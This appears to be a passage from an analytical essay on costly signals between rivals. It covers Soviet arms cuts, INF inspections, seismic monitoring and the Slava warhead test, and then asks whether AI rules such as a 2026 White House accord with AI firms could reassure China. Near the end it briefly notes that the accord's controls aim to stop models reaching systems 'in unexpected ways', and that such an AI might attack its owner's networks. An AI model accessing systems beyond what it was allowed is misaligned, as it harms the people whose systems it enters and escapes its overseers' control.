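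The cuts gave NATO more warning time. The National Intelligence Council judged that they virtually ended Moscow's ability to attack with only 24 to 48 hours' warning. For a larger attack on four fronts, it had estimated in September 1989 that NATO would have 40 to 50 days' warning. Moscow could send the tanks back, but it would have to move thousands of them across Poland, and Western intelligence could hardly have missed that.

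The withdrawal became harder to undo when the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell in 1989, which had not been part of Gorbachev's plan. By March 1990 Moscow had agreed to take all its forces out of Czechoslovakia and Hungary, which meant at least 11 divisions would leave the region instead of six. The Council also thought that Moscow now had to question whether it could move reinforcements through openly hostile countries. A Soviet leader who wanted to restore the old position would have had to reoccupy allied countries as well as send the tanks back.

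### Giving up more, and giving up what threatens most

Cuts can be asymmetric because a side gives up more than it receives or because it gives up what most threatened the other side, and cuts that meet one condition do not always meet the other.

The INF Treaty eliminated more than twice as many Soviet missiles as American ones. Richter gives the final count as 1,846 Soviet missiles and 846 American ones. (The two countries had declared 1,836 and 859 in November 1987 and later updated their data.) The Soviet Union also declared 851 launchers, compared with 293 American ones. The gap in warheads was wider because each of the 654 SS-20s could carry three, while the American missiles carried one each. The Soviet Union destroyed enough missiles to deliver about 3,150 warheads, nearly four times the American figure. Among the shorter-range missiles, the Soviet Union gave up 387 that were deployed,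 while the United States had none deployed.

The treaty looks less generous given which countries the missiles threatened. An SS-20 could hit almost any target in Western Europe but could not reach most of the United States. The American missiles in Europe could hit vital targets in the Soviet Union, and the Pershing II could do so within minutes. Moscow therefore traded weapons that mainly threatened America's allies for the removal of weapons that threatened its own territory. A greedy but level-headed Soviet leader might have liked that bargain. The treaty also widened a deal that the United States had already proposed. Von Hippel recalls that in November 1981 Reagan offered to cancel the planned American missiles if Moscow dismantled its SS-20s, SS-4s and SS-5s.

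Gorbachev received nothing in exchange for the troop cuts of 1988, which makes them more asymmetric than the treaty in the first sense. But they reduced the threat to NATO by less than the total of 500,000 suggests. Only 50,000 were to come from the forces in Central Europe. According to the National Intelligence Council, 260,000 were to come from east of the Urals or from the southern Soviet Union, far from NATO. About 60,000 of those were probably soldiers who had already left Afghanistan.

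The river-crossing units were a much smaller part of the speech, but they are better evidence. Bange explains in *Comments on and Contextualisation of Polish Documents* that from the early 1950s to the mid-1980s, Soviet doctrine called for stopping a Western attack and then quickly moving the war onto NATO territory. An army driving west through Germany has to cross one river after another, usually after the defenders have blown up the bridges. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, the Soviet forces in East Germany included six reinforced bridging regiments and six amphibious river-crossing battalions, whose wartime job was to get across the rivers of West Germany and Denmark.

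An army that means only to hold its ground needs assault units much less than one that plans to attack, although it would want some for counter-attacks. Sending them home was therefore very close to the ideal costly signal. Cutting half a million soldiers was a weaker signal, because a state can spare construction brigades and conscripts in Siberia whether or not it plans to attack. Some Western observers noticed the difference at once. The Los Angeles Times' *Pursuing Breathing Space With Unilateral Arms Cuts* called the cuts to assault forces perhaps the most important part of the announcement.

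Moscow only loosely carried out its promise to withdraw air assault and river-crossing units from Eastern Europe. By September 1989 the National Intelligence Council believed that four air assault units and two river-crossing units had left, but some of the crossing units' assets had apparently gone to other Soviet units in East Germany. Gorbachev had not said how many of these forces he would withdraw, so nobody could measure the shortfall exactly.

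### Acting alone and striking a bargain

In the early 1960s, the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way out of the arms race that he called GRIT, for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction. One side announces a series of small conciliatory steps and carries each out on schedule, whether or not the other side has promised anything. It invites the rival to respond in kind, chooses steps that are easy to check, and keeps enough weapons to defend itself. If the rival reciprocates, the next steps can be bigger. If the rival takes advantage, the first side answers firmly, but only enough to restore the balance, and then tries again.

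GRIT deals with a problem that also appears in Kydd's game, where a frightened state cannot risk a large opening step and a small one reveals little. Osgood's solution is to keep taking small steps. One could be a trick, but a greedy state would have to sacrifice more and more to fake a long series. The early steps will usually be easy to undo, since that is part of what makes them safe.

The test moratorium followed much of GRIT. Gorbachev announced it publicly, invited the United States to join, extended it repeatedly even though the United States did not, and kept his whole arsenal throughout. He departed from GRIT by repeating one step when he could have moved on to others. In March 1986 he also made the halt depend on American restraint, which made it more like a conditional offer than a unilateral initiative. The secret memo also shows that his officials saw the moratorium partly as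 a way to pressure Washington.

The American response was partial. Fieldhouse and Norris report that in August 1986 the House of Representatives voted 234 to 155 for a one-year halt to all but the smallest American tests, if Moscow accepted inspections on its soil. Experts from the two governments met three times that year to discuss testing but made little progress, and the Reagan administration kept testing.

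Gorbachev's cuts in Europe were closer to what Osgood had in mind. Their size and two-year timetable were public, and they went ahead although NATO made no matching cuts. All the other Warsaw Pact countries except Romania soon announced reductions too, totaling about 81,000 troops and 2,750 tanks. These reductions mattered because earlier signs had suggested that Moscow would make its allies fill any gap it left.

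The best example of reciprocation came slightly later, and the United States moved first. In 1991, worried about the safety of nuclear weapons in a disintegrating Soviet Union, President Bush began to withdraw over 3,000 short-range nuclear weapons from NATO countries. Von Hippel writes that Gorbachev responded by removing nuclear weapons from the Soviet ground forces, though he kept about 3,500 short-range warheads for other services. The two sides did this much faster than they could have negotiated a treaty.

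A unilateral step is stronger evidence of motive than a bargain, because the sender gets nothing in return, at least not openly. But the sender also sets the terms and can change them. The confusion over the withdrawn tanks could hardly have arisen under the INF protocol, which specified where to make the cuts. *Getting Your Message Across* (Bowen, 2021) classes arms control agreements as tying hands and troop cuts as sinking costs. The two Soviet cases do not fit that division very well, since the destroyed missiles were also a sunk cost, while Moscow could partly recover the cost of the tanks it stored in 1989.

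Governments can also combine the two methods, as they did with the INF Treaty. Moscow wanted the treaty to cover West Germany's shorter-range Pershing IA missiles, but Washington insisted that it cover only the two superpowers. Richter says agreement became possible only after Chancellor Helmut Kohl declared that West Germany would destroy the missiles on its own. The treaty also allowed the superpowers to make unequal reductions, because both would end at zero, so American negotiators could present the cuts as a Soviet concession while their Soviet counterparts presented the outcome as equal.

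### Did the cuts leave too much behind?

Critics objected at the time that the Soviet Union could make large cuts and still be far stronger than it needed to be. *Responding to the Gorbachev Announcement*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, put the Soviet armed forces at 5,096,000 people. Losing 500,000 would leave them more than twice as large as the American forces. The foundation added that a shrinking pool of recruits was making it hard for Moscow to keep so many under arms anyway, and asked whether the cuts would fall on combat troops or construction brigades. According to the Center for History and New Media's *Primary Sources*, Soviet conventional forces in Europe would still exceed NATO's.

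The objection is sound as it applies to totals. A country with 44,000 tanks between the Atlantic and the Urals can give up 10,000 more easily than a country with 15,000 can give up 3,000. The side with the larger stock has more old equipment to discard, so it can make an offer that looks generous while keeping everything it would use in a war.

A military cut should be judged by what the remaining forces can no longer do, so a small cut in the right place can matter more than a large one elsewhere. In a hypothetical case, an army needs 4,000 tanks to defend its front and 8,000 to attack. It can still do both after going from 20,000 tanks to 12,000, but if it goes from 9,000 to 7,000, it loses only 2,000 tanks and can no longer attack.

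The INF Treaty does very well by this test. It eliminated all of both sides' missiles in the class, and because the Soviet Union had more of them, it had to make larger cuts. A greedy state would be especially reluctant to give up such a lead.

The troop cuts meet this standard less well, though much better than the headcount suggests. The National Intelligence Council expected tanks to supply less than 40 per cent of the Soviet force's offensive strength in East Germany in 1991, compared with over half without the cuts. The reorganised infantry divisions were suited to defence and not designed for large attacks. But the tank divisions kept "substantial offensive punch", and the Council thought newer aircraft would make up for most of the air cuts by the late 1990s.

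Another reason for caution is that the Council had believed since the mid-1980s that the Soviet General Staff lacked confidence in a deep attack on NATO without large reinforcements from home. If so, Gorbachev was giving up the option of a surprise attack that his own generals already doubted would work, and even a greedy leader might have done that with fairly little loss. The larger, reinforced attack was the more valuable option, and the unilateral cuts only slowed it down. The Council expected Moscow to lose that option too, even after a full mobilisation west of the Urals, if the two alliances carried out the cuts they were then negotiating.

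## Verifiability: what inspectors could and could not see

The tank withdrawals reassured NATO partly because Western intelligence could watch the tanks leave. If nobody can check, a greedy state can announce a cut and keep the weapons.

Allowing foreign inspections was also a concession in itself. Before the mid-1980s, Moscow had never signed an arms agreement that put inspectors on Soviet soil, and it often called such proposals espionage. Inspections are riskier for a state that is hiding forbidden weapons than for one that has none, so agreeing to them may be a credible signal of compliance, although compliant states also have secrets to protect.

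### Why inspection is hard to agree on

Rivals rarely agree to disarm, even when both would save money and inspectors could expose cheating. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this is because inspections also reveal military secrets. An inspector looking for banned missiles on a base also learns what else the base holds and how to attack it. A workable deal must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal.

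In their model, one state can arm in secret while the other watches. Trying to arm costs *k* and succeeds in any one period with probability λ. If the attempt fails, the rival detects it with probability τ. *G* is how much better off the cheat would be with the new weapons than if caught and punished. *S* is what the two sides save by avoiding an arms race, and so the most that the rival can offer as a reward for compliance. Leaving out a small discount for delay, the deal deters secret arming if

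[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

The left side is the reward a cheater can expect to lose, either because the new weapons appear or because the rival catches the attempt. The right side is the expected gain from cheating.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that λ is 0.1, *k* is 1, *S* is 10 and *G* is 50. The rival then needs at least a one-in-three chance of detecting a failed attempt. If the weapon is twice as valuable, so that *G* is 100, the rival needs about an 89 per cent chance. Satellites and spies might catch 20 per cent of attempts, and inspectors could raise that. But if inspections good enough to catch more than 60 per cent would also expose the host to attack, a deal is possible only in the first case.

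Without that upper limit, a deal would always be possible in the model, however tempting it was to cheat, because the host could admit more inspectors. That result depends on both governments knowing everything in the model except whether the other is cheating, and real governments know much less.

Because of this trade-off, a state may refuse inspections even when it isn't hiding weapons. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but still kept inspectors out of some of Saddam Hussein's palaces and security offices. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam feared the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow him, as it was trying to do. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

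Accepting an inspection can reveal much more about a state than refusing one. Suppose 30 per cent of honest states would accept an inspection, compared with 3 per cent of cheats. Acceptance then multiplies the odds that a state is honest by ten, while refusal lowers them by only about a quarter. These figures assume the inspectors would find what a cheat was hiding. A cheat whose secrets are somewhere else can accept almost as easily as an honest state.

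### Troop exercises and the Stockholm agreement

The first Soviet concession on inspection concerned armies. In September 1986, 35 states meeting in Stockholm agreed on rules for military activity between the Atlantic and the Urals. The Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved* reported the terms:

- States had to announce exercises of at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks 42 days ahead.
- They had to admit foreign observers to exercises of more than 17,000 troops.
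- If a state suspected an unannounced build-up, it could demand an inspection from the air, and the host had to provide an aircraft within 12 hours.

The host had no right to refuse. The earlier rules, from 1975, had been voluntary, and compliance had ranged from patchy to non-existent.

No country had to accept more than three such inspections a year, each by a different state, so the United States could inspect the Soviet Union only once a year. The inspections made a secret build-up riskier, but inspectors could not work out the size of the Soviet army from a few flights. NATO had also wanted a yearly exchange of figures on troops and military spending, but did not get it.

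The trade-off came up in Moscow that August, when Marshal Akhromeev told the Politburo that inspectors would see how weak and disorganised Soviet divisions in Europe were. The political leaders overruled him. Coe and Vaynman infer from such decisions that the leadership had come to see inspection as embarrassing for the military but not dangerous for the country. Akhromeev's worry was still reasonable, since a rival that discovers a weakness can use it. Gorbachev may have considered an American attack so unlikely that the weakness hardly mattered, in which case his consent reflected his own trust in Washington.

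### Earthquake sensors near the test site

The seismic stations in Kazakhstan began as a private arrangement between the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) and the Soviet Academy of Sciences, signed in May 1986. Researchers from three American universities set up the first station on 9 July, according to *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program*. That day the Communist Party's Central Committee passed a resolution, *On building seismic stations in close vicinity to the USSR and USA* (1986), telling the Foreign Ministry to inform Washington that the Soviet government supported the work.

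Nearby instruments can detect much smaller underground explosions than distant ones can, because the highest-frequency seismic waves fade with distance. The agreement allowed three stations within 125 miles of the main test site at Semipalatinsk, according to the Los Angeles Times' *UC San Diego Seismologists*. The permanent equipment, in boreholes about 90 metres deep, was meant to detect explosions on the site as small as a few tons of TNT, compared with about 15,000 tons for the Hiroshima bomb. In September 1987 the scientists tested the network by setting off chemical explosions of 10 and 20 tons nearby, while three US congressmen and a group of reporters watched.

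The Reagan administration had refused to stop testing partly because it said nobody could verify a ban, according to *Soviets to monitor U.S. nuclear tests on site*. The project's sensors weakened that argument for Semipalatinsk, but they could not rule out a test somewhere else. On 1 August 1986, during the Soviet test halt, a tremor near the Arctic test site of Novaya Zemlya raised suspicions of a secret explosion. Regional records could not settle the matter, but Smith, in *Geosciences*, reports that data from more distant stations later showed it was an earthquake. An honest government has its own reason to want good sensors, because it cannot easily disprove a false alarm without them.

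The stations posed little risk to Soviet security because a seismometer records ground movement and not much else. Its data can help outsiders estimate the size of an explosion, but that information may favour the host. The United States had accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the agreed limit on the size of tests, and Amramina and Pilipenko, in *Советско-американский проект* ("The Soviet-American Project"), say the project helped show that the accusation was mistaken.

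### The factory gate at Votkinsk

The missiles covered by the INF Treaty were much harder to monitor. Satellites could count fixed silos, but these missiles were smaller and travelled on mobile launchers, which crews could move at night. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections anytime, anywhere, and the Soviet Union refused. Coe and Vaynman describe how the United States later turned against its own proposal because Soviet inspectors would have had the same access to American weapons plants. The CIA recommended dropping inspections altogether.

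The negotiators settled on narrower access. Inspectors could check the declared missile sites, watch the missiles being destroyed and return at short notice to check that none had come back. Each side could make up to 20 short-notice visits a year for the first three years and fewer for the next ten. The Associated Press' *Soviets, Adhering to INF Treaty, Make Surprise Tour of U.S. Base* (1988) describes the first Soviet visit, when ten inspectors arrived at an American air base near Frankfurt and announced an inspection.

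Each side could also keep monitors permanently at the gate of one missile plant. The Americans chose Votkinsk, west of the Urals, where Soviet workers had assembled the banned SS-20 and still assembled the SS-25, a long-range missile that the treaty allowed. The first stages of the two missiles looked too similar to tell apart at a glance. Opening every canister would have shown inspectors which missile was inside, but it would also have exposed the design of a legal weapon.

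The American solution was an X-ray machine at the plant gate that scanned part of the missile through its closed canister. The size of the second stage showed which type was inside. Up to 30 American inspectors lived beside the plant, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a rocket-motor plant in Utah. The Soviets later complained that the images showed several centimetres more of the missile than the rules allowed.

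The monitors could tell what left Votkinsk but could not rule out a hidden stock of missiles or a second factory. Coe and Vaynman note that American officials knew Moscow could conceal some violations and accepted this. A few hidden missiles would have been of little use, because the treaty banned test flights and crews could not have trained openly with them.

The INF case is Coe and Vaynman's best Soviet evidence, because a treaty followed a less intrusive method. But Gorbachev had also come to power by then, and he was less worried about American inspectors than the Soviet leadership of 1983 had been. The trade-off therefore depended partly on who was judging the risk, and Soviet consent reflected Gorbachev's views as well as the use of X-ray machines.

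Offers of inspection were weaker evidence than actual inspections. In 1987 the Soviet negotiator Yuli Vorontsov said that Moscow would let inspectors inside its missile plants, while Washington wanted them only at the gates. Some of these offers were probably bluffs. In earlier decades the United States had proposed inspections that it would not have accepted at home. It was confident that Moscow would refuse, so it risked very little by proposing them.

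### The radar near Krasnoyarsk

A few days after the chemical explosions of September 1987, Gorbachev's adviser Velikhov took the American visitors to see a huge unfinished radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. In *The Black Sea Experiment*, NRDC's Cochran (2011) recalls the tour as part of the same effort to show that the two sides could work together. The radar broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards. Moscow said this one was for tracking objects in space.

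American satellites had spotted the radar in 1983, and critics of arms control often cited it. *The Verification Issue* (Dewey, August 1987), a Heritage Foundation paper, argued that the Soviet record of violations made verification perhaps the most critical part of any new treaty.

The visit added little to what Washington already knew, because a radar of that size is easy to see from above. Battleships in the 1920s were also too big to build in secret, and Coe and Vaynman point out that the great powers limited them without inspections because spies and newspapers could count them. Visitors could look at the equipment and the quality of the building work, but they could not see what the radar's planners had intended.

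The tour was still unusual, because Moscow was letting its accusers see the evidence against it. But Soviet officials went on denying the violation for another two years. In October 1989, a month after Moscow promised to dismantle the radar, Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that it broke the treaty. The admission hurt Moscow more than the tour had, because it proved the critics right and gave them a reason to doubt other Soviet denials. But the damage was limited, because hardly anyone in Washington had believed the denials about the radar.

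### A warhead on the Slava

On 5 July 1989, American scientists working with NRDC boarded the Soviet cruiser *Slava* off Yalta, in the Black Sea, to test whether they could detect a nuclear warhead on a ship. Moscow wanted limits on long-range cruise missiles launched from the sea. Washington, which was ahead in these weapons, replied that nobody could verify such limits.

The Soviet navy had removed all the ship's cruise missiles except one, which carried a nuclear warhead. The Americans placed a germanium detector, which identifies radioactive materials by the energy of their gamma rays, on the launch tube, about 70 centimetres from the centre of the warhead. Cochran writes that a KGB officer stood over the team to enforce a ten-minute limit, but that the team stretched its recording time to about 24 minutes by adding time for setup and calibration.

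The readings clearly showed uranium-235 and plutonium-239, the main ingredients of nuclear weapons. Fetter and von Hippel (1990) report in *The Black Sea Experiment* that a Soviet team detected the warhead from farther away, using a helicopter that picked up its neutrons at up to 76 metres. Two other Soviet instruments missed the warhead. One of them, on a vessel alongside, could not distinguish the warhead's radiation from the natural radioactivity of the ship's steel.

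The warhead in the test was easy to detect because it was unshielded and in a known place on deck. In *Black Sea Experiment Only a Start*, Cochran (1989) accepted that a navy could defeat such detectors by shielding its warheads or keeping them on land until a crisis. He argued for combining detectors with other methods, such as seals on missile canisters and checks on shore.

The experiment also started an argument over what the readings had revealed. Fetter and von Hippel said that the gamma rays gave away no sensitive design information, but Russian weapons laboratories disagreed. According to the 2011 account, Cochran had heard that scientists at Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, compared the readings with a library of American designs and concluded that the warhead had two stages. This claim is second-hand, and Cochran did not think the finding harmed Soviet security. But it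 suggests that the risk of an inspection depends on what the inspectors already know, which the host can only guess. To reduce that risk, Cochran had proposed in 1989 that the detector report only whether certain materials were present and keep the rest of the readings hidden.

Fetter recalls in Columbia University's *Steve Fetter Oral History* that Soviet weapons scientists objected to the test and Gorbachev overruled them. The United States valued secrecy more in this case. Its government also opposed the test, and its navy did not want to set a precedent for Soviet inspectors on American ships because it refused to say whether those ships carried nuclear weapons.

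Moscow had a clear interest in limiting these missiles, because limits would have disadvantaged the United States more. The *Slava* test is therefore weaker evidence of Soviet restraint than it first appears, although showing a live warhead to foreigners was a remarkable step. The test did not lead to verified limits. Von Hippel notes that Washington promised only, without verification, to deploy no more than 880 of the missiles.

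### The biological weapons programme

While American inspectors were checking missiles, the Soviet Union was running a large secret biological weapons programme. It had joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and banned developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons, but had no inspections. Moscow then expanded its programme, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that was supposed to make medicines and vaccines. The work covered anthrax, plague and smallpox.

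One warning sign came in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had broken the Biological Weapons Convention.

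Coe and Vaynman's theory suggests why the germ programme would be so hard to police, though it is not one of their main cases. They expect inspection to be most difficult when a weapon is small, quick to make at many sites and similar to civilian products. A vaccine plant and a germ-weapons plant can use much the same equipment. To find the weapons work, inspectors would have needed access to drug factories and military laboratories across the Soviet Union, which would have exposed many legitimate secrets. The United States had similar worries. In 1991, even after learning about the Soviet programme, it opposed adding inspections to the convention, apparently to protect its own biological defence work.

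The Soviet refusal is a poor test of the theory, though, because Moscow had a simpler reason to keep inspectors out: it was cheating.

Moscow's compliance on missiles was weak evidence that it was keeping its other promises. Suppose an analyst in 1988 thinks Moscow is equally likely to keep all its arms agreements or only those that others can check. Perhaps 90 per cent of states that keep all their agreements would pass the missile inspections, and so would 80 per cent of states that keep only the checkable ones. Seeing Moscow pass should then raise the analyst's confidence that it keeps all its agreements from 50 to only 53 per cent.

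INF inspectors went to sites on an agreed list, and Soviet hosts chose what visitors saw at Krasnoyarsk and on the *Slava*. Finding no violations at a listed site therefore gave little evidence about unlisted ones. Inspectors could have supported a broader conclusion if they had been free to choose sites anywhere in the country.

It would also have been a mistake to infer from the germ programme that the missile inspectors' reports were unreliable. Pasechnik's revelations did not undo the destruction of any SS-20s, and an official who had just learned about the programme still had good reason to believe the reports, because they had never depended on Soviet honesty.

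The germ programme is harder to interpret as evidence of Soviet motives. A security-seeking state may cheat because it thinks its rival is cheating, and many Soviet scientists in the programme believed that the United States had a secret one too. However, a secret weapon cannot deter a rival that does not know about it, which makes a purely defensive purpose harder to believe. The programme also began long before Gorbachev took power. How much he knew in his first years is uncertain, but he had received a written report on it by May 1990, and the work did not stop then. An American official who knew all this could reasonably have trusted the missile inspections and still refused to take Gorbachev's word on germ weapons.

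## Consistency with domestic change, in Soviet reform and in AI rules

Inspectors could tell American officials what the Soviet Union was doing with its missiles but not what its leaders wanted. Many officials looked for evidence of those intentions in how Gorbachev treated his own citizens. Andrei Sakharov, the physicist and dissident, returned from internal exile in December 1986. His release left Soviet forces unchanged and so did not make NATO immediately safer, but a government that stops silencing its critics may have changed its mind about other things too.

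The political scientists Goldfien, Joseph and McManus first argued that leaders earn reputations abroad partly through their choices at home. *The Domestic Sources of International Trust* (2026) extends their idea to trust between rivals. According to Penn State's *McManus Publishes Article in APSR*, domestic choices have an advantage over arms cuts because they can help reveal a state's intentions without leaving it open to exploitation.

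### Why reform at home can reassure abroad

The argument rests on two assumptions. The first is that a government's aims at home are correlated with its aims abroad. The Cold War was partly a contest between political systems, so an American could reasonably think that a Soviet leader who allowed open debate was less likely to want to impose communism on others. A moderate correlation is enough in the model, though the rival learns more from a stronger one.

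The reform does not have to be liberal, as long as it suggests aims the rival can accept. When Park Chung-hee seized power in South Korea in May 1961, American officials worried about his past communist ties and withheld recognition and aid. Park cracked down on communists and pushed through economic reforms by undemocratic means. By October the American ambassador had written that the new regime offered much hope, and President Kennedy received Park at the White House before the end of the year.

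The other assumption is payoff independence, meaning that a state's gain or loss from a choice depends little on what its rival does. If Moscow scraps tanks, the result depends heavily on whether NATO takes advantage. By contrast, Soviet leaders hoped that glasnost, Gorbachev's policy of allowing more open speech and criticism, would reduce corruption and make the economy more efficient, and Washington could do little to prevent either.

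A peaceful but frightened state can therefore go ahead with such a reform before it trusts its rival. A greedy state's best excuse for keeping its tanks is that it fears an attack, but that is a poor excuse for refusing to release a physicist from exile.

### Why no reform is too large to risk

The model is a two-round game much like Kydd's. Mutual cooperation is worth 1 to each state and mutual defection is worth 0. The rest depends on three quantities:

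- *k* is what a state loses if it cooperates and its rival defects.
- *L* is what a security-seeking state gets from exploiting a cooperative rival. It is less than 1, because such a state would rather cooperate.
- β is the payoff independence of the opening move, from 0 to 1. At 0 the payoff depends fully on the rival's choice, and at 1 the rival's choice makes no difference.

The hardest case is a security-seeking state that feels certain its rival will defect. If it cooperates anyway, it gains β from a policy that it wanted for its own sake and loses (1 − β)*k* to exploitation. If it defects, it gets β*L*. Cooperating is better when

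β − (1 − β)*k* > β*L*, or equivalently β > *k*/(1 + *k* − *L*)

With *k* at 0.9 and *L* at −0.1, the threshold is 0.9 divided by 2, or 0.45.

| Payoff independence (β) | Payoff from cooperating | Payoff from defecting | Gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.90 | 0 | −0.90 |
| 0.3 | −0.33 | −0.03 | −0.30 |
| 0.45 | −0.045 | −0.045 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | −0.06 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 1.00 | −0.10 | 1.10 |

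Above an independence of 0.45, the state does better by reforming even if its rival is sure to exploit it, so distrust no longer holds it back. Making the reform ten times as important multiplies every figure in the table by ten. At an independence of 0.3, the loss from going ahead grows from 0.30 to 3.00, which is probably more than any trust it earns is worth. At 0.6, the state gains from going ahead, and that gain grows by the same amount. Arms cuts are much harder to size correctly. In Kydd's game, only a very narrow range of stakes worked.

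A large reform is also harder to fake. The article sets a greedy state's payoff from exploitation at 1.5. If independence is 0.6 and the rival defects, a greedy state gets 0.24 from reforming and 0.90 from refusing, and the gap widens as the reform gets bigger. Greedy states may still bluff when trust is already high, because they then have a good chance of exploiting a cooperative rival in the final round.

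Independence addresses only the danger from the rival. A reform can be risky for other reasons. Gorbachev's reforms, for example, helped break up the Soviet Union, which he was trying to save.

### Soviet reform as evidence

George Shultz later wrote that the release of a man of Sakharov's stature impressed some of Gorbachev's most severe sceptics. Emigration also increased. The 2026 article reports that exit visas for Soviet Jews rose from 1,000 in 1986 to 80,000 in 1988, an increase the CIA called remarkable. The 80,000 figure is probably too high for Jewish emigrants alone. The usual count for 1988 is about 19,000, which is still a very large increase, and 80,000 is closer to the total for all Soviet emigrants, including ethnic Germans and Armenians.

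Foreign Minister Shevardnadze even invited Shultz to give him a list of people who wanted to emigrate. Jack Matlock, Reagan's adviser on the Soviet Union and later ambassador in Moscow, thought that Shevardnadze's changing attitude to human rights probably did more than anything else to convince Shultz that the two men had compatible goals.

However, emigration fits the theory less well than it first seems. Since 1974 American law had tied normal trade terms to freedom of emigration, so what Moscow gained from issuing visas depended partly on Washington. Soviet leaders had also relaxed the rules before and then tightened them. About 51,000 Jews left in 1979, but only about 1,000 a year by the mid-1980s. An American official who remembered this had good reason to wait before drawing conclusions.

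The Communist Party's 19th Conference, in summer 1988, was harder to dismiss. Shortly before Reagan's visit that May, the Kremlin published proposals for the conference to loosen the political system further. Matlock was "electrified" and told Reagan that the Soviet Union would never be the same. The conference backed popular elections at lower levels of government and more independent courts. It spent little time on foreign affairs, which makes it unlikely that Gorbachev staged it for Americans. In September he removed several conservatives from senior posts. The CIA's senior Soviet analyst at the time recalled that sceptics had been able to argue until then that the country would drift back to the system of the 1970s, but that by the end of 1988 nobody could call the changes mere rhetoric.

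The three political scientists argue that trust began to build with reform at home, before the INF Treaty. The dates support this only in part. Gorbachev had already halted nuclear tests, accepted American seismic stations and agreed to inspections of military exercises before he freed Sakharov. The Party Conference met half a year after he and Reagan signed the treaty. Reform may still have made the treaty easier to reach. Shultz discussed the Soviet economy with Gorbachev at length in April 1987, and Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, said later that year that Gorbachev's reforms promised progress in arms talks.

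### How far domestic and foreign aims go together

A leader can relax controls at home and still use force abroad, so domestic reform is not proof of restraint. Nikita Khrushchev denounced Stalin's crimes in February 1956 and oversaw the release of huge numbers of prisoners. That November he sent tanks into Hungary, and in 1962 he put nuclear missiles in Cuba.

Perestroika, Gorbachev's programme of economic restructuring, was largely independent of the West because its main benefits were domestic. But a greedy leader would have wanted many of the same benefits, since a more efficient economy can pay for a larger army later. Free speech and elections are better evidence of peaceful intentions. A leader planning new conquests would have more reason to avoid these reforms, because newspapers can report a war's casualties and elected deputies can refuse to fund it.

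Suppose, again with invented percentages, that an American analyst is 20 per cent confident that Moscow is security-seeking and expects 80 per cent of security-seeking states to restructure their economies in this way. If half of greedy states would do it too, seeing Moscow restructure should raise the analyst's confidence only to about 29 per cent. Real elections would raise it from 20 to 50 per cent if they separated the two types as well as the troop cut did in the earlier example.

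### Would binding rules on AI developers reassure a rival?

The 2026 article suggests that domestic reforms could eventually help the United States and China begin to build trust, but it does not apply the idea to AI. The theory's two conditions conflict when applied to AI, at least for rules on a country's own developers.

Many AI rules are highly independent, meaning that a government gains from them whatever its rival does, but they reveal almost nothing about its foreign policy. Greedy governments, for example, also want to protect children from harmful chatbots. A rule that slowed the training of the most advanced models would be much more informative, because a state hoping for a decisive strategic advantage would strongly oppose it. However, how much a government loses by adopting such a rule depends heavily on whether its rival slows down too.

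American policy in 2026 shows how much that second concern can matter. In May, President Trump called off signing an executive order on advanced AI models because he disliked the text. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead". PPC Land reports that the draft would have given the government 90 days to review a model, and that the version Trump signed after industry pushback gave it 30. A Chinese official would have cared less about the shorter review than about the reason Trump gave for objecting.

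Higher stakes make this worse under the threshold formula. The threshold for payoff independence was 0.45 when the loss from being exploited, *k*, was 0.9. If falling behind in AI could mean domination by the other side, that loss might be ten times as large. With *k* at 9, payoff independence would have to exceed about 0.89 before a frightened state would act without trusting its rival. (The article's text describes the threshold as falling when *k* rises, but its formula implies the reverse.) Few rules that seriously slowed AI development would be that independent.

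Even the 90-day review would have been an ambiguous signal. It would have delayed a model's public release while giving the American government early access, an arrangement that a government seeking military advantage might want. China would have needed to know what officials could do with a model during the review before treating the delay as restraint.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, six American companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord had no deadlines at first, but the White House published five after the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December (listed in Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

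By 31 December 2026, each company is to:

- form an internal team to monitor model safety;
- hire an external auditor;
- announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls.

By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. Stan points out that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

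The accord deals with dangers that any government would want to avoid. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the controls should stop models from accessing digital or technical systems "in unexpected ways". A greedy state would also want these controls, since an AI that breaks into the wrong network is a poor weapon and may attack its owner's systems. A rival can therefore learn very little about American aims from the accord.

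None of the five deadlines involves showing anything to a foreign government, either. Only days before the accord was signed, Washington and Beijing had agreed to set up an AI dialogue, which Berkowitz reported was to meet by November. But The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) covered the accord together with Trump's refusal to cooperate with China on AI safety. Beijing had little reason to think the accord was meant for it.

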